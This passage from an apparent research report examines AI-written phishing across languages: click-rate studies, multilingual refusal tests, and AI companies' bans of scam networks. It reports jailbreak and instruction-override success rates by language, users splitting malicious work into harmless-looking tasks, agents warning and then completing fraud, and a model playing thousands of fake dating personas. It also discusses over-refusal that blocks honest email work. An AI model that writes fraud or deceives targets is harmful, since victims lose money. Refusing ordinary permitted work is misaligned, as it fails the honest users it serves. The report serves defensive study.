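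In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues surveyed 400 people living in the United States, 100 each with Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and English as their native language. Participants saw simulated phishing, ambiguous and legitimate emails, and the second-language English speakers were less likely to fall for the phishing than the native speakers. All were fluent in English, so an inability to read the emails can't explain the difference. Perhaps the second-language speakers read more slowly, or perhaps people who have moved abroad are more careful with official-looking mail in general. The groups differ in too many ways to tell from the survey which explanation is right.

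Thomsen and colleagues' respondents also described "weariness", evidently meaning wariness, about emails in their native language. This seems to contradict the Melanesian trial, in which the native language made people less suspicious. The difference makes sense if people compare the language of a message with the one they expect from its supposed sender. A church member in a Melanesian country might well write in the national language, but an email in Korean from an American bank would seem strange, even if the Korean were perfect. Similarly, Gibson observes that English is no warning sign in South Africa, because South Africans are used to receiving business messages in English.

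### Reading the message and believing it

Most of these results fit together if a click requires two things:

P(click) = P(reads the message properly) × P(believes it and acts, if read)

A phishing email in the recipients' own language can get more clicks even if it is no more convincing, because more people read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a Finnish company's staff properly read an unexpected English email and 10% of those readers click, giving a click rate of 6%. If 90% read the Finnish version and the same share of readers click, the rate is 9%, so the fraudster gets 50% more clicks. If the familiar language also raises the share of readers who click from 10% to 15%, the rate is 13.5%.

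If a phishing email is clumsily machine-translated into Finnish, 90% of recipients might still read it, but perhaps only 3% of those readers would believe it. The click rate would then be 2.7%, lower than for the same email in English. Fraudsters without a Finnish speaker therefore had to choose between English, which many recipients would skip, and bad Finnish, which few would believe. They can now avoid that choice by using a language model that writes fluent Finnish.

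| Study | Comparison | Result | Factor it probably concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spero and colleagues | The same emails in two languages, sent to people competent in both | More clicks on personal requests in the local language | Believing |
| Purhonen | English or local-language emails to non-native English speakers | More success in the local language | Both |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | How people say they treat English and native-language emails | English emails more often ignored | Reading |
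| Menon and colleagues | Refugees and students | No response from the refugees | Reading |
| Thomsen and colleagues | Native and fluent second-language speakers of English | Second-language speakers at lower risk | Believing |

None of these studies compared fluent with clumsy writing in the same local language, so the claim that fluency makes phishing more successful is still an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the participant in Melanesia who mentioned "correct" language evidently took correctness as a sign that the sender was genuine.

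Hasegawa and colleagues note earlier research in which non-native speakers were more susceptible to phishing. The two factors can also explain this result. Weak English protects people from messages they can ignore, but a foreign student can't ignore an English email about a visa or tuition fees, and may not know the language well enough to notice something wrong.

Comparing countries is a poor way to measure the effect of language. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested ways of helping people to examine links before opening them, first in the United States. Native speakers then adapted everything except the web addresses for 300 participants in Germany and 300 in Japan. The Germans fell for fewer phishing links than the Americans, while the Japanese who had no help fell for slightly more. But the Japanese participants were older, and the addresses stayed in the Latin script, which is not their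 own. The language of the instructions may have had nothing to do with the difference.

Language can also protect victims after a criminal has broken into their email account. Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2017), in *Email Babel*, set up 30 Gmail accounts as bait, with settings and newsletters in English, Romanian or Greek, and hid emails about fake bank accounts in half of them. They concluded that language plays a significant role in whether criminals can find sensitive information in a mailbox. The fraudster in the Tampere example likewise has to find the genuine invoices among thousands of Finnish emails. A model that can write Finnish can also search and summarise those emails, so it could increase losses more than it increases the click rate.

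### Whether models persuade equally well in every language

The comparisons so far have varied the language of a message but not whether a person or a model wrote it. A model could write flawless Finnish and still be less convincing than it is in English, which it learned from far more text. Researchers have often compared models with human persuaders, but almost always in English-speaking countries and on subjects such as politics and health.

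*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven such studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the average result for the model and for the humans, divided by the spread among individuals. The combined value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the results follow a bell curve, this means that a random person from the model's audience would be more persuaded than a random person from the human's audience 50.6% of the time.

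The studies behind this average differ widely. About three quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several factors together, models did better in conversations than with single messages, which would be consistent with the result of the romance-baiting experiment. However, they estimated six quantities from 12 data points and warn that the analysis may fit noise.

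The meta-analysis is of little use for other languages because it included only papers in English, and all seven studies recruited people through online panels, mostly in the United States. It is also dated, as it covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI beat skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters, even though these people had strong incentives to win. Parity with people is therefore too low an estimate of how persuasive current models are in conversation, at least in the language of those experiments.

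Political experiments provide the best evidence from outside the United States. Before three national elections, researchers had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports samples of more than 2,300 people in the United States, 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In the United States, the chatbots moved opposing voters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump and 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large.

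PsyPost describes the persuasive effect as robust across cultures and languages. The experiments show that a model can persuade people outside the United States, but they cannot show that it is more persuasive in Polish, because the countries also had different candidates and electorates. Canada, where most people speak English, showed the same threefold increase as Poland, so language is unlikely to be the main reason for it. The experiments also had no human persuader for comparison.

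Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from citing facts and figures. When the researchers prevented the model from doing so, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. A fake invoice relies instead on a false identity and a routine request, and the recipient does not know that anyone is trying to persuade them. Participants in the election experiments did know, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A model that can argue well in Polish can very probably write a plausible Polish invoice email, since that is the easier task, but this does not show how many people would fall for it.

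Few tests change only the language, partly because they are hard to run. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing* (2025) comes close to such a test. Its bilingual participants wrote charity adverts in English and Spanish, some with help from a model, Llama 3.1. The researchers chose Spanish partly because they could recruit enough bilingual writers online, which they describe as highly challenging for most other languages. Models have a huge amount of Spanish text to train on, so Spanish should be among the languages with the smallest gap with English. A gap is more likely in languages such as isiZulu, where experiments are hardest to run.

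### Whether AI has brought fraud to new languages

If fluent models have removed a barrier, fraud should have grown fastest in languages that fraudsters used to avoid. Security companies often say this has happened. In its *2025 International Phishing Benchmarks*, KnowBe4 says that English was the predominant language of global phishing before generative AI because the expertise needed to write in local languages made international campaigns hard to scale. KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training, and it offers an explanation for the trend without a comparison that could show the cause.

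Criminals were using local languages long before chatbots. *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page* (2014) examined clicks on phishing links and found 11 languages among the pages requested, including Hungarian, Japanese and Norwegian. For every language except English, the clicks came from places where it was an official language. According to *The Surge in Native Language Phishing Emails*, by the security company AnubisNetworks, the software kits that criminals use can usually infer a victim's language and select a matching text. This technique needs no language model, and it allows one person who writes good Japanese to supply thousands of fraudsters.

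AnubisNetworks also reports that 78% of phishing emails aimed at Japanese users were in Japanese. Phishing kits alone could produce that share, and a single measurement can't show an increase, although people often cite such figures as a sign of AI.

A security company's counts also depend on where its customers are. *International Threats* (Gannon, 2026) analyses phishing emails in the five most common languages after English, using emails that got past the filters of customers of Cofense, another security company, between May 2023 and May 2025. A new customer in Brazil would raise the count of Portuguese emails even if fraudsters had changed nothing. The data also begin about six months after the release of ChatGPT, so they include no baseline from before it. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* compares how ten language groups respond to training emails, but the groups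 also work for different employers in different countries.

Finland and Estonia make a more informative comparison, because both have small, related languages that few foreign fraudsters speak. Losses in Estonia tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the total reported by Finance Finland rose by only about 15%. If fluent models were the main cause of the Estonian increase, one would expect a larger rise in Finland. Finnish fraud may have become fluent a little earlier, Finnish banks may have blocked more of the increase, or the two totals may count different offences. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute Estonia's increase mainly to better grammar.

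Better evidence is possible because models did not become fluent in every language at once. A large email provider could count phishing by language each month in a fixed set of mailboxes, starting with mail from before 2022. If models are the cause, phishing in each language should start rising soon after models learned to write it well, and languages they still write badly should lag behind. A simultaneous rise in all languages would suggest another cause, such as new phishing kits or faster bank transfers. AI has probably caused fraud to spread to new languages, but no published figures of this kind show that it has, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

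### The experiment that is missing

No published field experiment appears to have varied both the author of a phishing email (model or human) and its language. Spero and colleagues varied the language, and the researchers in Braunschweig varied the author. Multiplying their results together would rely on the untested assumption that a model writes phishing emails equally well in each language.

The obvious design has four groups, so a Finnish employer could send its staff emails written in English by a model, in English by a person, in Finnish by a model or in Finnish by a person. Several native speakers should write the human emails in each language, so that the result does not depend on one person's talent, as it may have in Braunschweig. Each author, human or model, would get the same pretexts, the same facts about the recipient and the same link. The researchers would give employees a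 short English test before assigning them to groups at random, so that they could later check whether using Finnish increased success most among people with weak English. They would count opened emails, clicks and attempts to enter a password separately, to see whether language affects how many people read the emails, how many believe them, or both.

Suppose the aim is to detect a difference between click rates of 10% and 15%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of delivered emails needed in each of two groups is:

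n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two click rates would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. Each group therefore needs 683 emails, or 1,366 in total. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 915 per group.

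That is enough to compare English with Finnish, averaged over the two kinds of author. Testing whether the language changes how well the model does relative to a human takes more emails, because the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. If three of the four groups click at 10% and the other at 15%, the researchers need about 1,250 emails per group, or 5,000 in all, to detect this change.

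If colleagues compared their emails, they would spoil the test. The researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in a department the same version, but people in one department tend to behave alike, so each person would add less information. With departments of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.02 between colleagues, the number of people needed rises from 683 to about 940.

A single large employer could run a trial of this size. In Melanesia, 2,000 employees of the government received an email each month for four months. If each of them had received one email of every type, in random order, there would have been 2,000 emails per type, well over the required 1,250. A fifth group could receive clumsy, older machine translation, to measure how much fluency adds within the same language. A trial in Finnish alone would not settle the question for low-resource languages, because a model might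 match a native writer in Finnish but still write isiZulu that a native speaker would immediately distrust.

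## Whether a model can refuse to write fraud

An AI company can stop a fraudulent email if its model refuses to write it. To refuse, the model has to recognise the fraud from the request, in whatever language the fraudster uses.

### The missing-context argument

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that models usually can't recognise phishing in this way. The argument has four steps:

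1. A phishing email can be word for word the same as an ordinary one. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a link.
2. The malice lies in the web page or attachment behind the link, or in what the sender plans to do next.
3. The model that writes the text has access to neither.
4. A model can therefore refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails, including marketing and other honest messages.

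A fraudster can ask a model for a polite note about a corrected invoice, and the request breaks none of the model's rules. Developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules, but that would not stop requests like this one. A more intelligent model would not help much either, since a human copywriter who got the same request from a stranger would probably write the note too.

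Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children because these are harmful however they are used. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included non-consensual sexual images too, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

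After that correction, the argument depends less on whether a model can detect fraud than on how much harm it does by refusing when it can't. A developer can reasonably have a model refuse a whole class of requests if many of them are fraudulent and very few are honest work. The argument against refusing phishing is therefore only as strong as the claim that no such class exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where fraudsters use the text. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. But a scanner that reads only the text has the same difficulty recognising phishing as the model that wrote it, because malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form, as Heiding and Lermen note. An email service does better because it also has the sender's address and the link.

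### Requests that reveal the fraud

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that changing the model can sometimes make AI safer. Other measures belong in the system around the model or where people use it, and O'Keefe thinks choosing where to intervene takes judgement in each case. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model training useless. On phishing, they disagree about how many fraudulent requests look innocent.

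Some requests are clearly fraudulent. The user may say outright that the aim is to steal money, or the request may contain the evidence, such as a bank's name next to a web address that does not belong to the bank. Few honest people send such requests, so a model can refuse them with little harm to legitimate users.

Fraudsters can learn to leave evidence of fraud out of their requests. An experienced one will do so at once, but a beginner may waste an afternoon or give up. Refusals are useful to the extent that beginners give up, and no study described here has measured how many do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, rates the safeguards on models that companies host themselves as only modestly effective, and describes a continuing arms race between the companies and the people who get round the safeguards.

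### Six models and 240 requests

Besides their trial with older volunteers, Heiding and Lermen compared how often models from six companies refuse to write phishing. They gave the same 40 requests in English to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's Chat v3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Ten requests asked for phishing outright, ten asked for a suspicious kind of message without mentioning a crime, and twenty were written to talk the model out of refusing. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers and counted a phishing email as a failure even if it came with a warning.

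Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. During preparations for the trial with volunteers, Meta's model also wrote a phishing email after being told openly that the aim was to take people's money, so missing context cannot excuse its compliance.

The test is too small for a finer ranking. Each category had ten requests per model, so a 70% compliance rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 89%. Many of the requests were also model-generated variations on a few human-written ones, which makes them less informative than ten unrelated requests. All six models date from 2025, and their developers may have changed them since.

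Heiding and Lermen counted it as a failure when a model wrote a message without being told its purpose. A real relative or office might send some of these messages, so Narayanan and Kapoor would call many of the failures unavoidable. The test also contained no honest requests for comparison, so it cannot show whether Claude and GPT-5 are better at recognising fraud or refuse more of everything that looks like it. A better test would make the fraud unmistakable and add similar honest requests. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) takes the first of these steps by having models play the seller in a marketplace scam that their instructions describe plainly.

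A user can also try again after a refusal. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one email, which is enough for generic phishing.

Refusals hinder a fraudster more in a long conversation with a victim than in a short one. A model that complies with 90% of requests would have only a 12% chance of writing twenty replies in a row without refusing. After each refusal, the fraudster has to try again or write the reply unaided while the victim waits. Repeated attempts also leave a record that the company can use to monitor accounts.

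### Agents that see more of the fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about models that produce text. Many models now work as agents, which use tools to read an inbox, open links and send messages. If the fraudster in the Tampere example gave an agent the whole job, the agent would have the lookalike web address, the copied login page, the stolen password and the invoice with the changed account number. No honest bookkeeper needs that combination, so an agent that refused it would turn away almost no legitimate work.

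The fraudster could hide the purpose again by giving each part of the job to a different agent, but would then have to join the parts together, which is much of the work an agent saves. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggested that testers watch for models able to carry out a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles to taking over an account, so that others would have early warning and could prepare defences. They did not discuss whether such a model would be better able to refuse.

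An agent with enough context to recognise a fraud may still carry it out. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test by an international network of AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), worked as agents with simulated tools. Each language had 156 tasks, about half on fraud and the rest on leaks of sensitive information.

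In 93 of the tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. In English, Model A refused 49% of these requests and Model B 33%. For the openly fraudulent requests alone, the rates were 58% and 44%. Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then did it anyway. In a Farsi task, one agent started on a phishing email, recognised the risk and sent the user a warning instead.

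The tools only imitated real ones, and some agents noticed this, which may have made them more willing to comply. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the exercise mainly aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. It had taken place by July 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often the best current agents refuse. It does show that giving a model more context is not enough unless the model is also trained to act on that context.

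Agents can also work for the recipient. An agent that reads the clerk's inbox in Tampere has the sender's address, the link and the earlier emails from the real supplier. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email agents under 10 sets of standing instructions, collecting 220,000 judgements. With some instructions, one model let through under 1% of phishing emails, but the rate depended strongly on the instructions. This supports the case for downstream defences, because the same kind of model that cannot identify phishing it is asked to write may catch it in an inbox.

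### Safeguards in ten languages

Heiding and Lermen tested refusals only in English. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also tested only in English, but it warns that safeguards often depend on the language. An earlier exercise by the same network of institutes compared ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

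*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime such as money laundering, and some were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Native speakers or other fluent annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. An answer could be acceptable without being a refusal if it was harmless.

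On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The share was slightly lower in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. So the safeguards against ordinary harmful requests did not collapse outside English, even in Kiswahili or Telugu.

The models were weaker against attempts to override their instructions. Such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time. In the Korean study, the models' answers differed between Korean and English in 127 attempts, of which 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. A fraudster who tries to override a model's instructions may therefore gain more from switching languages than one who simply asks.

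The grading method also made a large difference. The exercise used both human annotators and a model to grade the answers, and their grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the rate was no more than 5%. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the model often graded as acceptable.

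The Japanese team published the full counts for one set of 400 requests:

| Model | Unacceptable answers, according to people | Of these, caught by the judge | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted. Relying on it alone would have put Model 1's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no would seem impolite.

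Translation caused further errors. Machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of it. One French answer counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the question. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting requests to each culture instead of translating them literally. That would make the requests more realistic but harder to compare between languages.

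### Fraud by agents in nine languages

The later exercise on agents is more relevant to phishing because half of it concerned fraud. It dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. In the table, "all fraud tasks" includes some in which an honest user's files or web pages contained hidden malicious instructions. "Openly harmful requests" combines fraud with leaks of sensitive information. Some percentages combine results that Seah and colleagues report separately for smaller groups of tasks.

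| Language | All fraud tasks, passed by Model A | Passed by Model B | Openly harmful requests, refused by Model A | Refused by Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 39% | 49% | 33% |
| Kiswahili | 49% | 16% | 33% | 13% |
| Japanese | 48% | 30% | 44% | 27% |
| French | 44% | 45% | 43% | – |
| Hindi | 44% | 27% | 41% | 31% |
| Farsi | 36% | 24% | – | – |
| Korean | 34% | 22% | – | – |
| Mandarin | 32% | 25% | 31% | 26% |
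| Telugu | – | – | 22% | 19% |

Model A refused less than half as many openly harmful requests in Telugu as in English. With 93 requests in each language, this gap of 27 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps between English and French, Hindi or Japanese could be. The amount of digital text in a language does not explain the whole pattern, because Model A also did badly in Mandarin, which has an enormous amount.

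One fraud task required the agent to pose as customer service for a Kenyan phone company and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a link. The web address in the request contained the word "fake". Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, even though the evidence of fraud was there in both languages.

The French team looked for a similar pattern and found none. Given similar tasks about deceptive emails, a model might refuse in English and comply in French, or the reverse, depending on the exact wording. In languages that models know well, small changes in a request may matter as much as the language.

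Passing a task did not always mean behaving safely. In Kiswahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, compared with 4 of 13 in English. The Farsi team saw a similar pattern in the tasks on sensitive information and suspected that the models were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve. In Telugu, Model A only partly carried out 36% of the fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English.

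Translating the tools was harder than translating the requests. If a task gave a name in Telugu script and the agent converted it to Latin letters, the tool found no match and the task failed. Automated judges also did worse than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For one fraudulent request, a judge correctly marked the agent's behaviour as a failure in English and as a pass in Telugu.

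The Canadian team gave the harmful requests to Granite Guardian, a small model that only decides whether a request is harmful. It did much better than the agents, flagging 99% of the fraud requests in Telugu and 100% in Farsi. This suggests a company could add a cheap check in languages where its main model refuses too rarely. But the team doesn't report how often Granite Guardian flagged harmless requests, and a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%.

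### Refusing, or failing to understand

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) deals most directly with the problem of mistaking incompetence for safety. It tested tool-using models in seven languages and checked separately whether they had understood the request. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 64.3% of requests in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, so by that measure they were safer in the lower-resource languages.

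The same models correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. Real refusals made up 70.1% of their harmless answers in English and 23.3% to 60.8% in the other six languages. In those six, the rest were mostly unusable text or answers that avoided the task because of the language.

Larger models did better. Real refusals were the most common kind of harmless answer in every language for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and for closed models. This is good news for the companies whose models write the best Finnish or Telugu, because those models are also the most likely to detect a harmful request in those languages.

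Two studies of Nigerian languages are less reassuring, though they tested older models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. *LSR* used only 14 requests per language, so the gap between English and Yoruba could be due to chance, but the gap between English and Igala is too large to be.

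A model that refuses less often does not necessarily give criminals more useful help, because it may misunderstand the request and answer with nonsense. A better command of the language also does not have to make a model more dangerous, though the Farsi team feared it would. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them.

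Some models understand a harmful request but still fail to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, from tests on open-weight models, that these models represent the harm internally, but that this does not lead them to refuse. If so, developers may be able to extend refusals to a new language without teaching the model from scratch what fraud is. That would not help the small models that could not identify the goal of the request.

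None of these studies included Finnish. Models have far more Finnish than Yoruba to learn from, so refusal rates in Finnish are probably closer to those in English, but that is a guess. The joint exercises also translated the whole task into each language, whereas a fraudster who speaks no Finnish would write the request in another language and ask for a Finnish email. A clerk in Tampere may therefore depend on the model's safeguards in English or Russian.

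### Models that run without their developer

A company that hosts its own model can stop harmful answers by training the model to refuse and by running separate filters over requests and answers. Rescorla explains that neither method is secure once anyone can download the model. Users can leave out the filters, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing, with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it.

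Rescorla therefore reaches a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but by a different argument. Even if one model could recognise every fraudulent request, a well-funded fraudster could use another model that never refuses. The fraudster would have to supply the computing power and accept slightly worse results than the best closed models produce.

Researchers in Braunschweig wrote all their spear phishing with small open-weight models for a few cents an email, so refusals by commercial chatbots would not have prevented any of it.

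This alternative is less attractive in a low-resource language. A small model that understands fewer than half of the requests in a language is unlikely to write a convincing email in it. Fraudsters who want good isiZulu may therefore depend on large models. Most of them would have to use these models through a company or rent expensive hardware to run them. Refusals by AI companies could therefore prevent more fraud in low-resource languages than in English, although some models refuse least often in those languages. This advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve.

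Many fraudsters also keep using commercial chatbots although they have an alternative. The former romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI had used ChatGPT to polish messages and draft replies. These requests are so ordinary that a model could hardly have refused based on any one of them alone.

### What refusing costs honest users

A stricter model would refuse more fraudsters, but they are a tiny minority of the people who want help with an email. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster. A model that refuses 90% of the fraudulent requests and only 1% of the honest ones would refuse about 111 honest requests for every fraudulent one.

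*GuardPhish* (2026), a project to keep open-weight models from writing phishing, classifies a request as phishing whenever its intent is uncertain. It counts genuine invoices as legitimate if they come from an authentic source, but a model that sees only the request cannot check the source. A public chatbot that applied this rule strictly would block a lot of ordinary office work.

If a model refused to write anything that resembles phishing, marketers would notice first, because limited offers work well as phishing but honest shops also send them every day. A translator may need an English version of a Finnish scam email for a bank or the police. A model that judges the text alone will refuse this legitimate request because the email is fraudulent.

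Security trainers have the hardest time justifying their requests to a model, because they really do want a convincing phishing email. Most of the field experiments on model-written phishing also depended on models willing to write it. A fraudster can give the same explanation as a trainer, and the model cannot check whether it is true. The company could verify such customers and put fewer restrictions on their accounts, but the model cannot make that decision from the wording of a request.

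Over-refusal can vary by language too. Vij and colleagues report that one of their models was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English and often refused to answer harmless questions. If a company made its model stricter about invoices and payment reminders in Finnish, native speakers could still write their own. Immigrants with a business in Finland and foreign suppliers with Finnish customers would lose most, because they need the same help with the language as the fraudster does.

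## How AI companies detect and ban fraudsters

A company that hosts its own model can use account monitoring, which means reviewing a customer's activity over time as well as individual requests, and banning accounts that misuse the service. A Finnish payment reminder for an honest foreign supplier may read exactly like one for a fraudster, but the two accounts' activity is likely to differ over a few weeks.

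### What an account shows

The fraudster in the Tampere example might ask for a list of accounting staff one day, a copy of a login page the next, and a polite email about an invoice on the third. Many honest customers make one of these requests, but very few make all three from an account that uses the same payment card as one the AI company has already banned.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and that each warning sign is 20 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. For an account with n signs:

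odds of fraud = (1 / 9,999) × 20ⁿ

The probability of fraud is 0.2% with one sign, about 4% with two, 44% with three and 94% with four. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which they rarely are. For example, a customer may hide their location and pay in an unusual way because the company does not serve their country, so those two signs together are little more evidence of fraud than one of them.

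A person can also spend days reviewing an account, while a model has to answer a request within seconds. But the Tampere fraud needs only a few requests, so the email may reach the clerk before anyone looks at the account. A romance scam takes weeks of conversation, so a ban can still interrupt it.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that reviewing requests one at a time can miss a lot. A user in Iran was building malware and phishing pages with Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Reviewing the whole account could show that those tasks were connected. But the user had spread the work over free accounts in 16 separate organisations, so Anthropic first had to link the accounts.

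### From a warning sign to a ban

Some bans are automatic. In October 2024, a North Korean group that targets software developers with fake job offers opened four accounts with Anthropic. The company's systems banned two of them before the group had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the others, according to Anthropic (2025). The group had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to it. This kind of check can only catch people who reuse addresses, domains or other details that are already known.

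AI companies can identify fraudsters they don't already know about only if the fraudsters give themselves away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Investigators can then look for other accounts with the same payment details, phrases or invented company names, and compare them with public websites and adverts.

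Other investigations begin with a tip. WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead on one scam network, and an independent researcher told Anthropic about a Telegram bot that sold AI help to romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered replies in several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. AI companies also share information with messaging services so that the services can close the accounts fraudsters use to reach victims.

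In June 2026 Google also sued the alleged operators of Outsider, a service that sold ready-made phishing sites to criminals with little technical skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the operation used Google's model, Gemini, to help make fake pages, and sent text messages about brokerage accounts and phone company rewards. Google attributes more than a million scam websites to Outsider, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026). Closing the Gemini accounts would have left those websites running, but a court order can target them directly. Google said that an order in an earlier case effectively shut down a similar service, Lighthouse, within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring*.

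### Fraud in languages the operators did not speak

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a job scam that is the clearest case of translation. Chinese-speaking users, probably in Cambodia, offered people high pay for trivial work, such as more than $5 for liking one TikTok video. Recruits then had to pay deposits to unlock their supposed earnings. The operators used ChatGPT to translate each target's message into Chinese, wrote a reply in Chinese, and had ChatGPT translate it into the target's language. They did this with English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

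The operators sent one of their text messages to a batch of apparently random British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. ChatGPT does not seem to have written the routine WhatsApp message that followed. The operators could send the same message to everyone, and needed the model once a target wrote something of their own. OpenAI banned the operators' accounts but could not tell how many targets had paid. At least some probably had, because they were demanding refunds.

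The WhatsApp lead revealed a larger network in 2026. Its members, probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates from the scammers' own messages that they targeted hundreds of people. Some of the messages mention victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed evidence to other companies and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the same people to return. Some conversations also concerned workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape, so the bans may have affected people whom the network was holding by force.

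In the third case, Claude did much more than translate. A Chinese app studio ran over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and Claude played most of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to seven per person each day. The targets were in the United States and paid to keep chatting. Gig workers hired by the studio made up about a quarter of the profiles and handled what Claude could not, such as live video calls.

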